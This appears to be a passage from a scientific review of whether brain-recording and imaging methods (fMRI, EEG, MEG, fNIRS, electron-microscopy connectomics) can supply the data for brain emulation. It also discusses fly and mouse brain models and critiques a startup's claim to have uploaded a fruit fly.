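Functional MRI (fMRI) relies on a magnetic difference between oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen slightly distorts the magnetic field around it, which makes the nearby MRI signal fade faster. When neurons become active, the vessels deliver more oxygen than the cells use, so the share of oxygen-poor haemoglobin falls and the signal rises, usually by a few per cent.

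Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this response takes about ten seconds to rise and fall. A scanner can take an image every second or two, but successive images mostly record the same slow response. In a person listening to speech, more than 20 words can influence a single image. At the resting rates typical of human cortex, 2,000 neurons would fire between 10,000 and 80,000 spikes during one response, and the scan would show them all as a single rise in brightness.

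Typical studies use voxels 3 mm wide. The best recent scans are much finer, as the table shows. The last column is based on an assumed density of 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, the density in the human cortex sample mapped with electron microscopes in 2024.

| Functional scan of living people | Voxel width | Coverage | Cortical neurons in a voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical study | 3 mm | Whole brain | about 430,000 |
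| 11.7 tesla (2026) | 1.2 mm | Whole brain | about 28,000 |
| 7 tesla (2023) | 0.56 mm | Whole brain | about 2,800 |
| 10.5 tesla (2026) | 0.35 mm | Part of the brain | about 700 |

The cerebellum is far more crowded. By its average density, a 0.56 mm voxel there would contain about 100,000 neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues credit the 11.7-tesla Iseult scanner with functional imaging below 0.5 mm, but the 2024 work they cite produced only anatomical images. The first whole-brain functional scans came two years later, when Obriot, Amor and colleagues (2026), in *Human fMRI at 11.7T*, scanned four young men with 1.2 mm voxels. An earlier attempt on two volunteers had failed to detect the default mode network, a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together at rest. One suspected cause was vibration from the gradient coils, which made the magnetic field fluctuate. After the team redesigned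 the gradient pulses and added motion correction, the network appeared in all four men. The team also tried 0.8 mm voxels, but only to measure noise and only in part of the brain. In one comparison at that size, the signal was two to three times as steady as at 7 tesla, so the stronger magnet may eventually achieve finer whole-brain resolution. For now, the 7-tesla scanner's 0.56 mm is still the finest of these whole-brain results.

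The 10.5-tesla scans are better evidence that small voxels reveal something new. In *Bridging the gap with invasive imaging*, Knudsen, Lazarova and colleagues (2026) showed four people flashing checkerboards and scanned part of their visual cortex. Activity peaked in the middle layer, where signals from the eyes mainly arrive. One of the four also had a 7-tesla scan with 0.8 mm voxels, which did not show the peak. Knudsen and colleagues estimate that each of the smaller voxels contains fewer than 2,000 neurons, which is consistent with the table.

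Their results also show that such detail is easily lost. When they deliberately misplaced the estimated layers by about a quarter of a millimetre, in opposite directions in different slices, the activity profile changed significantly. One participant moved more than 2 mm during two runs, and those runs didn't show the expected pattern. Veins also cause errors because they carry oxygen-poor blood from the active neurons towards the surface of the cortex, so part of the signal appears in the wrong place. Stronger magnets and smaller voxels reduce this effect but don't eliminate it.

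*Scaling the mountains*, an article on magnets above 7 tesla, puts the ultimate vascular limit of fMRI at the spacing between capillaries, 40 to 50 micrometres. A cube that size contains only one or two cortical neurons. The diffusion of water sets a similar limit. A 45-micrometre voxel gives about 1/470 of the signal of a 0.35 mm one, so making up the difference by averaging would take 470² times as long. Knudsen and colleagues needed about 15 minutes of data for a clear map, so the same scanner would need around six years at 45 micrometres, and the blood response would be just as slow.

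### Attempts to detect neurons directly

A scanner that detected neural activity directly would avoid the delay. In 2022, Jang-Yeon Park's team in South Korea seemed to have done this in mice with a method called DIANA ("direct imaging of neuronal activity"). They gave a small shock to the animals' whisker pads and reported a signal peak in the matching part of the cortex 25 milliseconds later.

DIANA gets its speed by repeating a stimulus. In *No observation of DIANA signals in rats at 7.0 and 17.2 Tesla*, Cloos, Selingue and colleagues (2024) flashed a light every 200 milliseconds. After each flash, the scanner measured one line of the image data 40 times, at intervals of 5 milliseconds. Eighty flashes supplied enough lines for 40 complete images. Even if the signal were real, this method would show the average response to a repeated stimulus, not a brain's spontaneous activity, which does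 not repeat exactly.

Other laboratories couldn't find the signal. *No Replication of Direct Neuronal Activity-related (DIANA) fMRI in Anesthetized Mice* (Choi, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original protocol, run with a stronger magnet, reliably detected only the blood response. *Initial experiences with Direct Imaging of Neuronal Activity (DIANA) in humans* (Hodono, Rideaux and colleagues, 2023) reports that five experimental designs also failed to find the signal in people. Cloos and colleagues then tried rats with visual stimuli, for which the original work had reported a change of 0.5%. They saw no change, although their data would have revealed one as small as 0.1%.

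The Transmitter's *Authors retract Science paper on controversial fMRI method* describes two ways a false signal could arise. In one replication, the electrical pulse that synchronised the scanner with the stimulus shifted data collection by 10 microseconds, enough to create a peak. Another team saw a peak only when it left out data that didn't resemble the expected result. Park's team retracted its *Science* paper in 2025.

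They have not given up on the signal entirely. In the original recordings, it peaked first in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and then in the cortex, the same order that electrodes show. That was the best evidence for DIANA, but their later analysis found changes across the whole brain and at various times, which a brief touch to the whiskers shouldn't cause. Because so many replications have failed and the artefact has a good explanation, the method offers nothing an emulation project could use.

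### Preserved brains and tiny samples

Preserved brains allow much longer scans. In 2019 Brian Edlow and colleagues published a 100-hour scan of a woman's whole preserved brain, made at 7 tesla with 0.1 mm voxels. Each voxel in the cortex held about 16 neurons.

Smaller brains are easier to image at high resolution because the receiving coil can sit closer to the tissue. *Rapid Whole Brain Motion-robust Mesoscale In-vivo MR Imaging using Multi-scale Implicit Neural* (2025) includes a monkey brain scanned after death with 0.125 mm voxels. For human fetal brains, *Imaging of Embryonic and Fetal Brain Development Using MRI Microscopy* gives resolutions of about 0.1 mm for anatomical scans and 0.2 mm for diffusion scans.

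Longer scans soon become impractical. Halving the voxel width of the 100-hour scan to 0.05 mm would take 64 times as long with the same equipment, or almost nine months.

MR microscopy gets around this by wrapping a small coil closely around a small sample, so that the coil picks up far more signal from each nucleus. In 2002 Luisa Ciobanu and colleagues achieved voxels of 3.7 × 3.3 × 3.3 micrometres this way. Freely moving water diffuses that far in under three milliseconds, so such scans also need strong gradients and very short measurements. The voxels are smaller than most neurons' cell bodies but still about 70 times as wide as the thinnest axons. Cutting a brain into samples small enough for these coils would also give up MRI's main advantage over electron microscopy.

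MRI leaves preserved tissue intact, so a laboratory could scan a human brain before cutting it into slabs for staining, then use the image as a guide when putting the slabs back together in software. The scan might also show large areas that the fixative did not reach.

### Fitting and checking a model with MRI

Researchers have built human-scale models from MRI. The Digital Twin Brain, a simulation with 86 billion neurons, takes the density of neurons in each region from structural scans and the long-range connections from diffusion scans. For such models, MRI supplies averages over blocks of tissue 3 mm wide, so the modeller has to fill in the individual neurons and synapses by rule.

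Functional scans can't pin those details down. The most intensive datasets contain about 200 hours of scanning per person. Suppose all 200 hours had 0.56 mm voxels, which would divide the brain into about 6.8 million, and that each voxel gave one independent measurement every ten seconds:

6.8 million × 72,000 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹ measurements

The human neocortex alone has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, or more than 300 for every measurement. The number per independent measurement is even higher, because neighbouring voxels share much of their signal.

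Functional MRI scans are more useful for testing an emulation than for building one. If researchers built an emulation from the preserved brain of someone who had been scanned while alive, they could give it the same pictures or sentences the person was given in the scanner and compare the activity region by region. They would first have to convert the emulation's spikes into a predicted blood signal, so a mismatch might come from the conversion rather than the emulation. A match would be modest evidence that the emulation is accurate, because the blood signal, like the signal from a surface electrode, combines the activity of many neurons.

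## EEG, MEG and near-infrared spectroscopy

Electroencephalography (EEG), magnetoencephalography (MEG) and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) record brain activity from outside an intact head. Their equipment can be lighter and more portable than an MRI scanner, and EEG and MEG are also far faster than functional MRI. None of the three can distinguish single neurons.

In the table, the EEG figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, the MEG resolution from *Neuro‐XR Primer*, and the fNIRS depth limit from *Photon transport through the entire adult human head* (Radford, Gradauskas and colleagues, 2025).

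| Method | What it detects | Measurements a second | Depth | Resolution | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | 250 to over 1,000 | Mainly outer cortex | 1 cm or more | Moderate |
| MEG, fixed helmet | Magnetic fields | 1,000 or more | Mainly cortex; deep signals are faint | About 3–5 mm | Head must stay still |
| MEG, wearable | Magnetic fields | 1,000 or more | Slightly better for deep signals | Similar | Head and body can move if the background field is controlled |
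| fNIRS | Oxygen in the blood | Typically about 10 | At most 4 cm below the scalp | Roughly 1 cm or more | Moderate |

### Voltages on the scalp

Most of the EEG signal comes from pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. These cells lie side by side with their longest dendrites at right angles to the cortex's surface, so when many of them receive input together, their small currents add up. Spikes contribute little because they are brief and neighbouring neurons rarely fire at exactly the same time. EEG can take a measurement every millisecond, but it mostly records slower changes in the input that many neurons share.

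The skull conducts electricity poorly, which spreads each voltage over a wide area of scalp. Caps with 128 or more electrodes improve the resolution somewhat, but they can't undo most of this blurring. At 40,000 neurons per square millimetre of cortex, even a patch 1 cm on each side contains about 4 million neurons.

EEG can record for hours or days, and some systems let people move around, but signals from the muscles and eyes contaminate the recording. Zanichelli and colleagues report that eye movements and blinks produce signals 10 to 100 times larger than the brain's.

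### Magnetic fields outside the head

The currents that produce the EEG signal also create magnetic fields. *A fully integrated whole-head helium OPM MEG* gives their strength as a few hundred femtotesla, over a hundred million times weaker than the Earth's field. MEG therefore usually needs a magnetically shielded room.

The skull barely distorts the magnetic fields that MEG measures. Qin, Cao and colleagues explain in *The dual future of OPM-MEG* (2026) that brain, bone, scalp and air affect magnetic fields almost equally but differ sharply in electrical conductivity. This gives MEG finer resolution than EEG, but a patch of cortex 3 to 5 mm wide still contains roughly 400,000 to a million neurons.

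Distance is a bigger problem. According to *Revolutionizing Pediatric Neurophysiology With Magnetoencephalography*, the MEG signal falls with the square of the distance from its source. Conventional sensors work at −269 °C, and their insulation keeps them about 2 cm from an adult's scalp. A source 15 mm below the scalp is therefore 35 mm from the nearest sensor. A source 60 mm below the scalp, near the middle of the brain, is 80 mm away, so its signal is about a fifth as strong.

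Wearable sensors called optically pumped magnetometers need no such cooling. Most contain a small cell of warm metal vapour, usually rubidium, whose effect on a laser beam changes with the magnetic field. *Efficacy of Optically Pumped Magnetometers in Detecting Activity From the Cerebellar Cortex* gives their distance from the scalp as about 5 mm. By the inverse-square rule, that makes the signal about three times as strong for the shallow source but only 1.5 times as strong for the deep one. *Movement Related Beta-Band Modulation with OPM-MEG* cites a theoretical gain of up to sevenfold, which would require a very shallow source or a poorly fitting conventional helmet.

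The wearable sensors are also noisier. Qin and colleagues put the noise at about 10 femtotesla in a one-hertz band, compared with 2 to 4 for the cooled sensors. Much of the stronger signal therefore only offsets the extra noise, although *Neuro‐XR Primer* reports that the overall signal-to-noise ratio has been similar or better.

The clearest improvement is that people can move more freely during a recording. Volunteers wearing the sensors have nodded, stretched, taken drinks and played a ball game in a shielded room. Qin and colleagues also describe a recent system that tracked activity in the motor cortex while someone used a smartphone in an ordinary office, with coils around the room to cancel the background field. Long whole-head recordings outside shielded rooms are still a goal. Arrays have also grown, from a 128-sensor whole-head system to a newer 384-channel one that measures the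 field in three directions.

Wearable sensors have detected abnormal discharges from the hippocampus and amygdala, deep in the brain, in epilepsy patients who also had implanted electrodes. Such discharges involve many neurons firing together, so they are much easier to detect than ordinary activity at the same depth.

### Near-infrared light

Blood absorbs near-infrared light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries. In fNIRS, a light source on the scalp shines two or more wavelengths into the head, and a detector a few centimetres away collects the small share that scatters back out. If absorption along the light's path changes by Δμ, the detected intensity changes from I₀ to I:

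ln(I₀ / I) = Δμ × L

Here L is the distance the light travels through the affected tissue. Using two wavelengths lets software separate changes in oxygen-rich blood from changes in oxygen-poor blood. The resulting haemodynamic signal is as slow as the one in functional MRI.

Radford and colleagues cite an estimate that, with source and detector 5 cm apart, about 5% of the light's path is in grey matter and 65% is in the scalp and skull. Scattering makes the path about 6.5 times as long as the direct distance, or roughly 32 cm, of which 1.6 cm is in grey matter. With the team's absorption figures, a 1% rise in grey-matter absorption would dim the detected light by less than 0.5%. A change in scalp blood flow can easily hide such a small effect.

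Diffuse optical tomography reduces this problem by using many overlapping pairs of light sources and detectors. Closely spaced pairs mostly sample the scalp and wider ones reach the cortex, so software can separate the scalp signal from the cortical signal and estimate depth. Boston University (2025) reported that its researchers regularly used whole-head systems with 200 optodes (individual sources and detectors). More optodes give sharper maps of the outer cortex. Hair blocks light, however, and movement can shift the optodes.

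Radford and colleagues tested whether light could cross a man's head. They shone a 1.2-watt laser at one side and placed a detector on the other, 15.5 cm away. The laser emitted about 5 × 10¹⁸ photons a second, and the detector registered about one. The photons' arrival times matched a simulation of light crossing the head, and the team subtracted the background it had measured with the laser blocked. This is good evidence that some light got through.

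The experiment used 30 minutes of data on each of two days. The man had fair skin and no hair, and ScienceAlert reports that the experiment failed with the other seven participants. In the simulations, many photons travelled around the brain through the clear fluid surrounding it, and only 6% of the average path was in white matter. At one photon a second, it would take almost three hours to collect the 10,000 photons needed to measure brightness to within 1%, even without the detector's background noise, which is far too slow to follow a ten-second blood response.

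### The source-location problem

EEG and MEG take readings from outside the head, and software has to use these to estimate which parts of the brain were active. But different patterns of activity can produce the same readings.

Neurons on the two walls of a narrow cortical fold point in opposite directions, so their signals partly cancel. If the left wall has a strength of 5 and the right wall 3, sensors outside the head respond much as they would to strengths of 4 and 2, or 2 and 0. Because the walls are only a few millimetres apart and every sensor is several centimetres away, an extra sensor measures almost the same difference. Noise easily hides the small discrepancies that remain.

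Some activity would be invisible even to perfect sensors. In a perfectly spherical head, a current that points straight towards or away from the centre produces no magnetic field outside, however strong it is. In general, if x is the pattern of activity and L is the matrix that converts it into readings y, then

y = Lx

If n is a pattern that produces no readings, then Ln = 0, and

L(x + n) = Lx = y

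EEG and MEG readings can't show whether a current is present if it produces no signal at the sensors. In a perfectly spherical head, MEG would miss all radial currents, which point directly toward or away from the scalp. Real heads aren't perfect spheres, so MEG can pick up some of these currents, and adding EEG helps because it can detect some that MEG misses. But even the combined readings don't determine a unique pattern of currents in the brain. Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1853 that different currents inside a conductor can produce identical voltages on its surface, and adding magnetic measurements doesn't remove the ambiguity.

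Software therefore has to add assumptions. It may look for the weakest currents that fit the data, or for a few active patches on a cortex mapped by MRI. Such assumptions can work well for locating the source of an epileptic seizure, which may really be a single patch, but they don't let the software recover the separate activity of a million neurons within a patch.

Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives a sense of how far short the readings fall. Suppose that 306 MEG sensors all recorded independent signals up to 100 Hz, with 100 times as much signal power as noise. They could carry at most

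306 × 100 × log₂(101) ≈ 204,000 bits a second

The 2013 estimate for electrodes implied that a perfectly compressed record of one neuron's spikes takes about 50 bits a second. Even on these generous assumptions, the sensors could carry the spikes of at most about 4,000 neurons, and only if the brain encoded the spikes for that purpose.

Calculating EEG and MEG readings from a known pattern of currents is much easier than inferring the currents from the readings, because each pattern produces a definite set of readings. Like functional MRI, EEG and MEG could therefore help to test an emulation, and they could reveal timing errors that functional MRI would miss.

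### Typing with EEG, MEG and implants

Decoding experiments give a practical measure of how much information a recording contains about one task. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested EEG and MEG on the same typing task. Thirty-five healthy volunteers read Spanish sentences one word at a time, remembered them briefly and typed them without seeing the text. Twenty did this with EEG and 20 with MEG, including five who did both. A neural network called Brain2Qwerty predicted each character from half a second of data around the keypress, and a language model then corrected its output.

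The team measured the character error rate, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a sentence, divided by its length. It averaged 32% for MEG and 67% for EEG. The best EEG participant (61%) did worse than the worst MEG participant (45%). InfoQ (2026) gives later averages of 29% and 65%. The comparison somewhat favours MEG, because its system had 306 channels to EEG's 64, and most participants used only one of the two, but the gap is too consistent to be due to a few unusual people.

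A standard formula converts these error rates into information. If there are N possible characters and the error rate is e, each character conveys

log₂ N + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂(e / (N − 1)) bits

With 29 possible characters, MEG gives about 2.4 bits per character and EEG about 0.7, out of a maximum of 4.9. At the volunteers' typing speed, that is about 6 bits a second for MEG and 2 for EEG. These figures are probably too high, because the formula treats all characters as equally likely and counts the language model's corrections as information from the brain signal. They also leave out any information in the recordings that isn't about typing.

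A second version used far more MEG data. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The new system no longer required the timing of each keypress. Its average word error rate was 39%. The rate for the best participant was 22%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

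Implanted electrodes do much better. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two people who could not type because of paralysis attempted the finger movements for a standard keyboard while electrodes recorded from their motor cortex. One reached 110 characters a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. The other reached 47, according to Nature Asia (2026).

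| Recording | Participants | Data per person | Character error | Word error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, 2025 | 20 | About 1 hour | 67% | Not given |
| MEG, 2025 | 20 | About 1 hour | 32% | Not given |
| MEG, 2026 | 9 | 10 hours | 31% | 39% |
| Implanted electrodes, 2026 | 2 | As few as 30 sentences for calibration | Not given | 1.6% in the faster participant |

The tasks differ, but the implant performed better even though it recorded from only a small part of the brain. Clear signals from a few relevant neurons are more useful for decoding finger movements than blurred signals from the whole cortex.

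Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) suggests that more data alone could narrow the gap, because accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data. That is plausible for typing. More training data can help a decoder use the recorded signal better, but it can't recover details that never reached the sensors. The Decoder reports that half the MEG sensors gave nearly the full performance, which would make sense if neighbouring sensors recorded much of the same information.

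### Heard and imagined words

Words that people only hear are harder to decode. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (2025) used EEG and MEG recordings from 723 people. According to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026), MEG was again easier to decode than EEG, and accuracy rose with the amount of data per person and the number of recordings averaged. The same paper gives 88% as the best reported word error rate for whole sentences.

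Some of the apparent success in decoding language comes from the timing of words rather than from brain activity. If researchers cut a recording at the start of each word, the length of each piece reveals how long the word lasted. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, describes a decoder whose first choice was right 90.6% of the time with real MEG and 66.3% of the time with random noise. When every piece had the same length, the scores fell to 5.1% and 1.5%. The real recordings still did better than noise, but most of the original score had come from timing. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (November 2026) reported little overall difference between sentence-decoding scores for brain recordings and for matched noise.

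The typing results pass this check. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a test that replaced Brain2Qwerty's MEG data with synthetic signals with the same timing structure. Accuracy, with each character weighted equally, fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, close to the 3.45% expected by chance.

Imagined speech has been the hardest to decode. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes an experiment with one person and five words. Decoders identified silently read words 30 to 40% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but did no better than chance on imagined words. The reading signal came mainly from the visual cortex, about 150 milliseconds after the word appeared, so the decoders may have detected the word's appearance rather than its meaning.

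### Decoded words and the mechanism behind them

A decoder can produce the right words without capturing how the brain chose them. One participant in the 2025 study typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS", and Brain2Qwerty produced the intended sentence, "EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS" ("the benefit outweighs the risks"). Its language model, trained on Spanish Wikipedia, helped correct the text. The 2026 system's language model could also invent text. It once produced "had she not fallen down the stairs" for the sentence "cars are not allowed on this road".

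Lévy and colleagues found that Brain2Qwerty tended to confuse keys that were close together on the keyboard, which suggests that it relied mainly on brain signals related to movement. Those signals indicate which key a person is pressing, which an ordinary keyboard already records, but not how the brain remembered the sentence or planned the words. Two people with very different memories and language circuits could make the same finger movements.

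## Tests of whether each kind of data can yield a working model

An instrument can have high resolution and still miss something a model needs. Researchers have tested for this in two ways. Some record an animal's neurons, scan the same tissue and check how well the wiring explains the recordings. Others build a model from one kind of data and compare its predictions with measurements from a living brain.

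### Recording and scanning the same mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has come closer to this than any other experiment on a mammal. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the project recorded the activity of 75,909 excitatory neurons in one mouse before scanning the tissue containing them.

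The team used a two-photon microscope to record the mouse in 14 sessions over a week. In each session it watched about 84 minutes of video, mostly ten-second clips of films, sport and virtual scenes. Six clips appeared ten times per session so that the team could measure how consistently each neuron responded. The mouse then travelled to the Allen Institute, where staff worked in shifts around the clock for 12 days to cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices.

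Software detected 524 million synapses in the electron microscope images (Zanichelli and colleagues give 523 million). In a check against 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand, 96% of the software's detections were real, and it found 89% of the real synapses. At those rates, about 20 million of the 524 million detections are false, and the software missed about 60 million real synapses.

Far fewer neurons have both a reliable recording and a reliable wiring map. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand between the two sets of images. Software matched more, but its matches agreed with the experts' about 84% of the time, or 90% after the least certain ones were dropped. Proofreading axons is a bigger bottleneck. Each axon takes 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. By September 2024, proofreaders had worked on the axons of 1,433 neurons, though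 many of these were still incomplete. One fully proofread neuron had 1,412 output synapses, of which 365 were onto cells with a matched recording.

The recordings also left out inhibitory neurons. Each session covered only about 8,000 cells, so MICrONS shows how tens of thousands of neurons responded to videos, but not the activity of all of them at any one moment.

### Similar neurons connect more often

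Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the data to test whether neurons that respond alike tend to connect. They started with 148 neurons with proofread axons and found 4,811 recorded neurons that received synapses from them.

Neighbouring neurons often respond alike whether or not they connect, so the team compared the neurons each axon connected to with neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of it but formed no synapse. The connected neurons responded more like the axon's own neuron, both within and between visual areas. This pattern depended on what the neurons responded to, such as a particular texture or movement. Once an axon and a dendrite had come close, their neurons were no more likely to connect if they responded to the same part of the screen.

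Larger synapses also tended to join more similar neurons, but the correlation was only 0.032, so synapse size accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in similarity. With 6,608 pairs, an effect this small is statistically clear, but it is useless for predicting how a particular neuron responds. Some real connections are missing from the map, which would make the overall tendency look weaker than it is. Ding and colleagues did not run the wiring as a model, so their results don't show whether a wiring map of this tissue could reproduce its activity.

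Synapse size could still be a good guide to synapse strength despite the tiny correlation, because two neurons can have a strong connection and still respond to different things. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues measured strength directly by recording from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the synapses between them with an electron microscope. Strength rose in proportion to size. This is good evidence that connection weights can be estimated from images, although the study covered only a small number of connections between one kind of neuron.

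### Signals in worms and zebrafish

Stimulation experiments on worms test the wiring more directly. In their 2023 study of 23,433 pairs of worm neurons, Francesco Randi and colleagues found that some signals not expected from the wiring disappeared in mutant worms that release fewer neuropeptides. These included signals that normally arrived in under a second. The measured signals also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than anatomical models did.

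Molecular annotation could help, because many of the unexpected signals travelled from neurons that make a peptide to neurons that have its receptor. A map of peptides and receptors could show where such signals are possible, but not how strong they are.

Zebrafish are a middle step between worms and mice. In 2024 Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues built a model from the wiring of part of a larva's brainstem. The model predicted how neurons there represent eye position, and its predictions agreed statistically with recordings from other fish. ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models predict the next half-minute of activity in recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva. Researchers are mapping the same larva's wiring, which will let them measure how much a connectome improves the predictions.

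### A fly model with one free parameter

The best test of wiring data so far is a model of the fruit fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the female fly's connectome. Every neuron obeys the same equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its recent input, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage has a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts (mV) per synapse. The change is positive if the sending neuron's predicted transmitter is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. A neuron rests at −52 mV and fires when v reaches −45 mV.

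The connectome supplied the synapse counts, software predicted the transmitters from the images, and earlier fly research supplied nearly all the other values. The only free parameter was the 0.275 mV. With these values, a spike that arrives through one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 mV. A single spike would therefore have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so most neurons fire only when several spikes arrive close together.

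When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection weights, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 types also made the fly extend its proboscis, although the model predicted that none would.

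The model's predictions in this experiment were 95% correct, but always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%, because most of the neuron types tested have no effect on the proboscis. The model found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect, a more informative result than the overall score. Across 164 predictions of all kinds, it was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

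One success was surprising because earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not completely if the fly tasted strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

Every neuron in the model is silent until stimulated, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress. The model missed the effect of one type of neuron, probably because that type works in a living fly by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also got wrong a second type, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. The model leaves out gap junctions, hunger and other internal states, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be exact. The model is strong evidence that researchers can use wiring to identify the neurons behind simple reflexes, but much weaker evidence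 that they can use it to reproduce a brain's activity over time.

### The claim of an uploaded fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its antennae and ate. The company claimed that a complete emulation of a fly's brain was controlling the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed criticism, quotes Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, as writing "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

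Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team, which includes Shiu, combined the 2024 brain model with an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts virtual tastes and dust into activity in the model's sensory neurons. It then reads the activity of a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and translates it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk forward". Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The video also showed activity in the visual system, which the company calls "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

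Critics objected that most of the behaviour came from the body model rather than the brain model. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon's model had none of them. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could have produced much the same video by telling the body to groom when dusty, eat when it tastes sugar and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that pre-programmed controllers could make even random signals look like a fly's behaviour. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a valid test must compare activity inside the model with activity inside a living fly.

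Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading. But by that standard, the 2024 model was already a partial upload, and Eon added a body but little new evidence about the brain. The critics are right that the video doesn't show an emulation, and Eon concedes most of their technical points in its account.

A second wave of demonstrations followed the release of the male fly's connectome in September. Mineault (2026) examined several in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* In one, a virtual fly seemed to play a video game, but it had trained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Most of the demonstrations whose source Mineault could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement.

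### Testing the wiring in a body

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported a better-controlled experiment in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They modelled 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and kept the 2024 model's parameters unchanged. They connected the network to a simulated body with two fixed rules. Odours and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of leg motor neurons set walking speed and direction.

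The team also ran the comparison that Eon's video lacked. They rewired the network so that each neuron kept the number and signs of its connections but had different partners. Each version then searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources.

| Version | Average number of sources reached | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 | 95% |
| Rewired network | 5.8 | 18% |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 3.45 | 11% |
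| Random walk at the same speed | 2.2 | 7% |
| Earlier leg commands replayed with the senses off | About 0.6 | 2% |

All the networks had the same body and rules, so the body can't explain the difference between 95% and 18%. The fly's actual wiring mattered, which answers the objection that any signal would work. But this doesn't show that the model works like a fly internally.

Other results from the same study suggest that the model falls short in several ways. Before using the body, the team tested 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour against criteria written in advance, and seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of the synapses onto its target. The last link in the fly's escape response failed. This link relies partly on gap junctions, which the connectome leaves out, and it worked once the team added an artificial connection equivalent to about 100 synapses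 on each side.

The model's response to smells was also wrong. An odour activated 68% of the main cells in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the activity into a realistic range. A pair of large inhibitory neurons that help keep this activity low in real flies were excitatory in the model, because software had predicted the wrong transmitter for them.

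Activating a particular steering neuron on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The simulated fly still found nearly every odour source, which supports the Carboncopies Foundation's argument that success at a task can't show that a model's internal activity is correct.

*The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes still work when engineered parts move the body, but coordination requires substitutes for missing components. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the connectome into the structure of a network that learns to control a fly's body. Such training can hide gaps by adjusting the other parameters until the body walks well, whether or not they match a real fly's. An untrained model is therefore a stricter test of the wiring data.

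### A mouse model trained on recordings

The opposite approach is to ignore the wiring and learn from activity. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on over 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice. The network learned to predict each neuron's response from the video the mouse was watching and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size.

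The team then froze the network's shared core, which represents what the mice's visual systems had in common, and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. They scored the predictions by correlation, scaled so that 1 was the best possible score given the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse was enough for a typical score above 0.65, while networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour.

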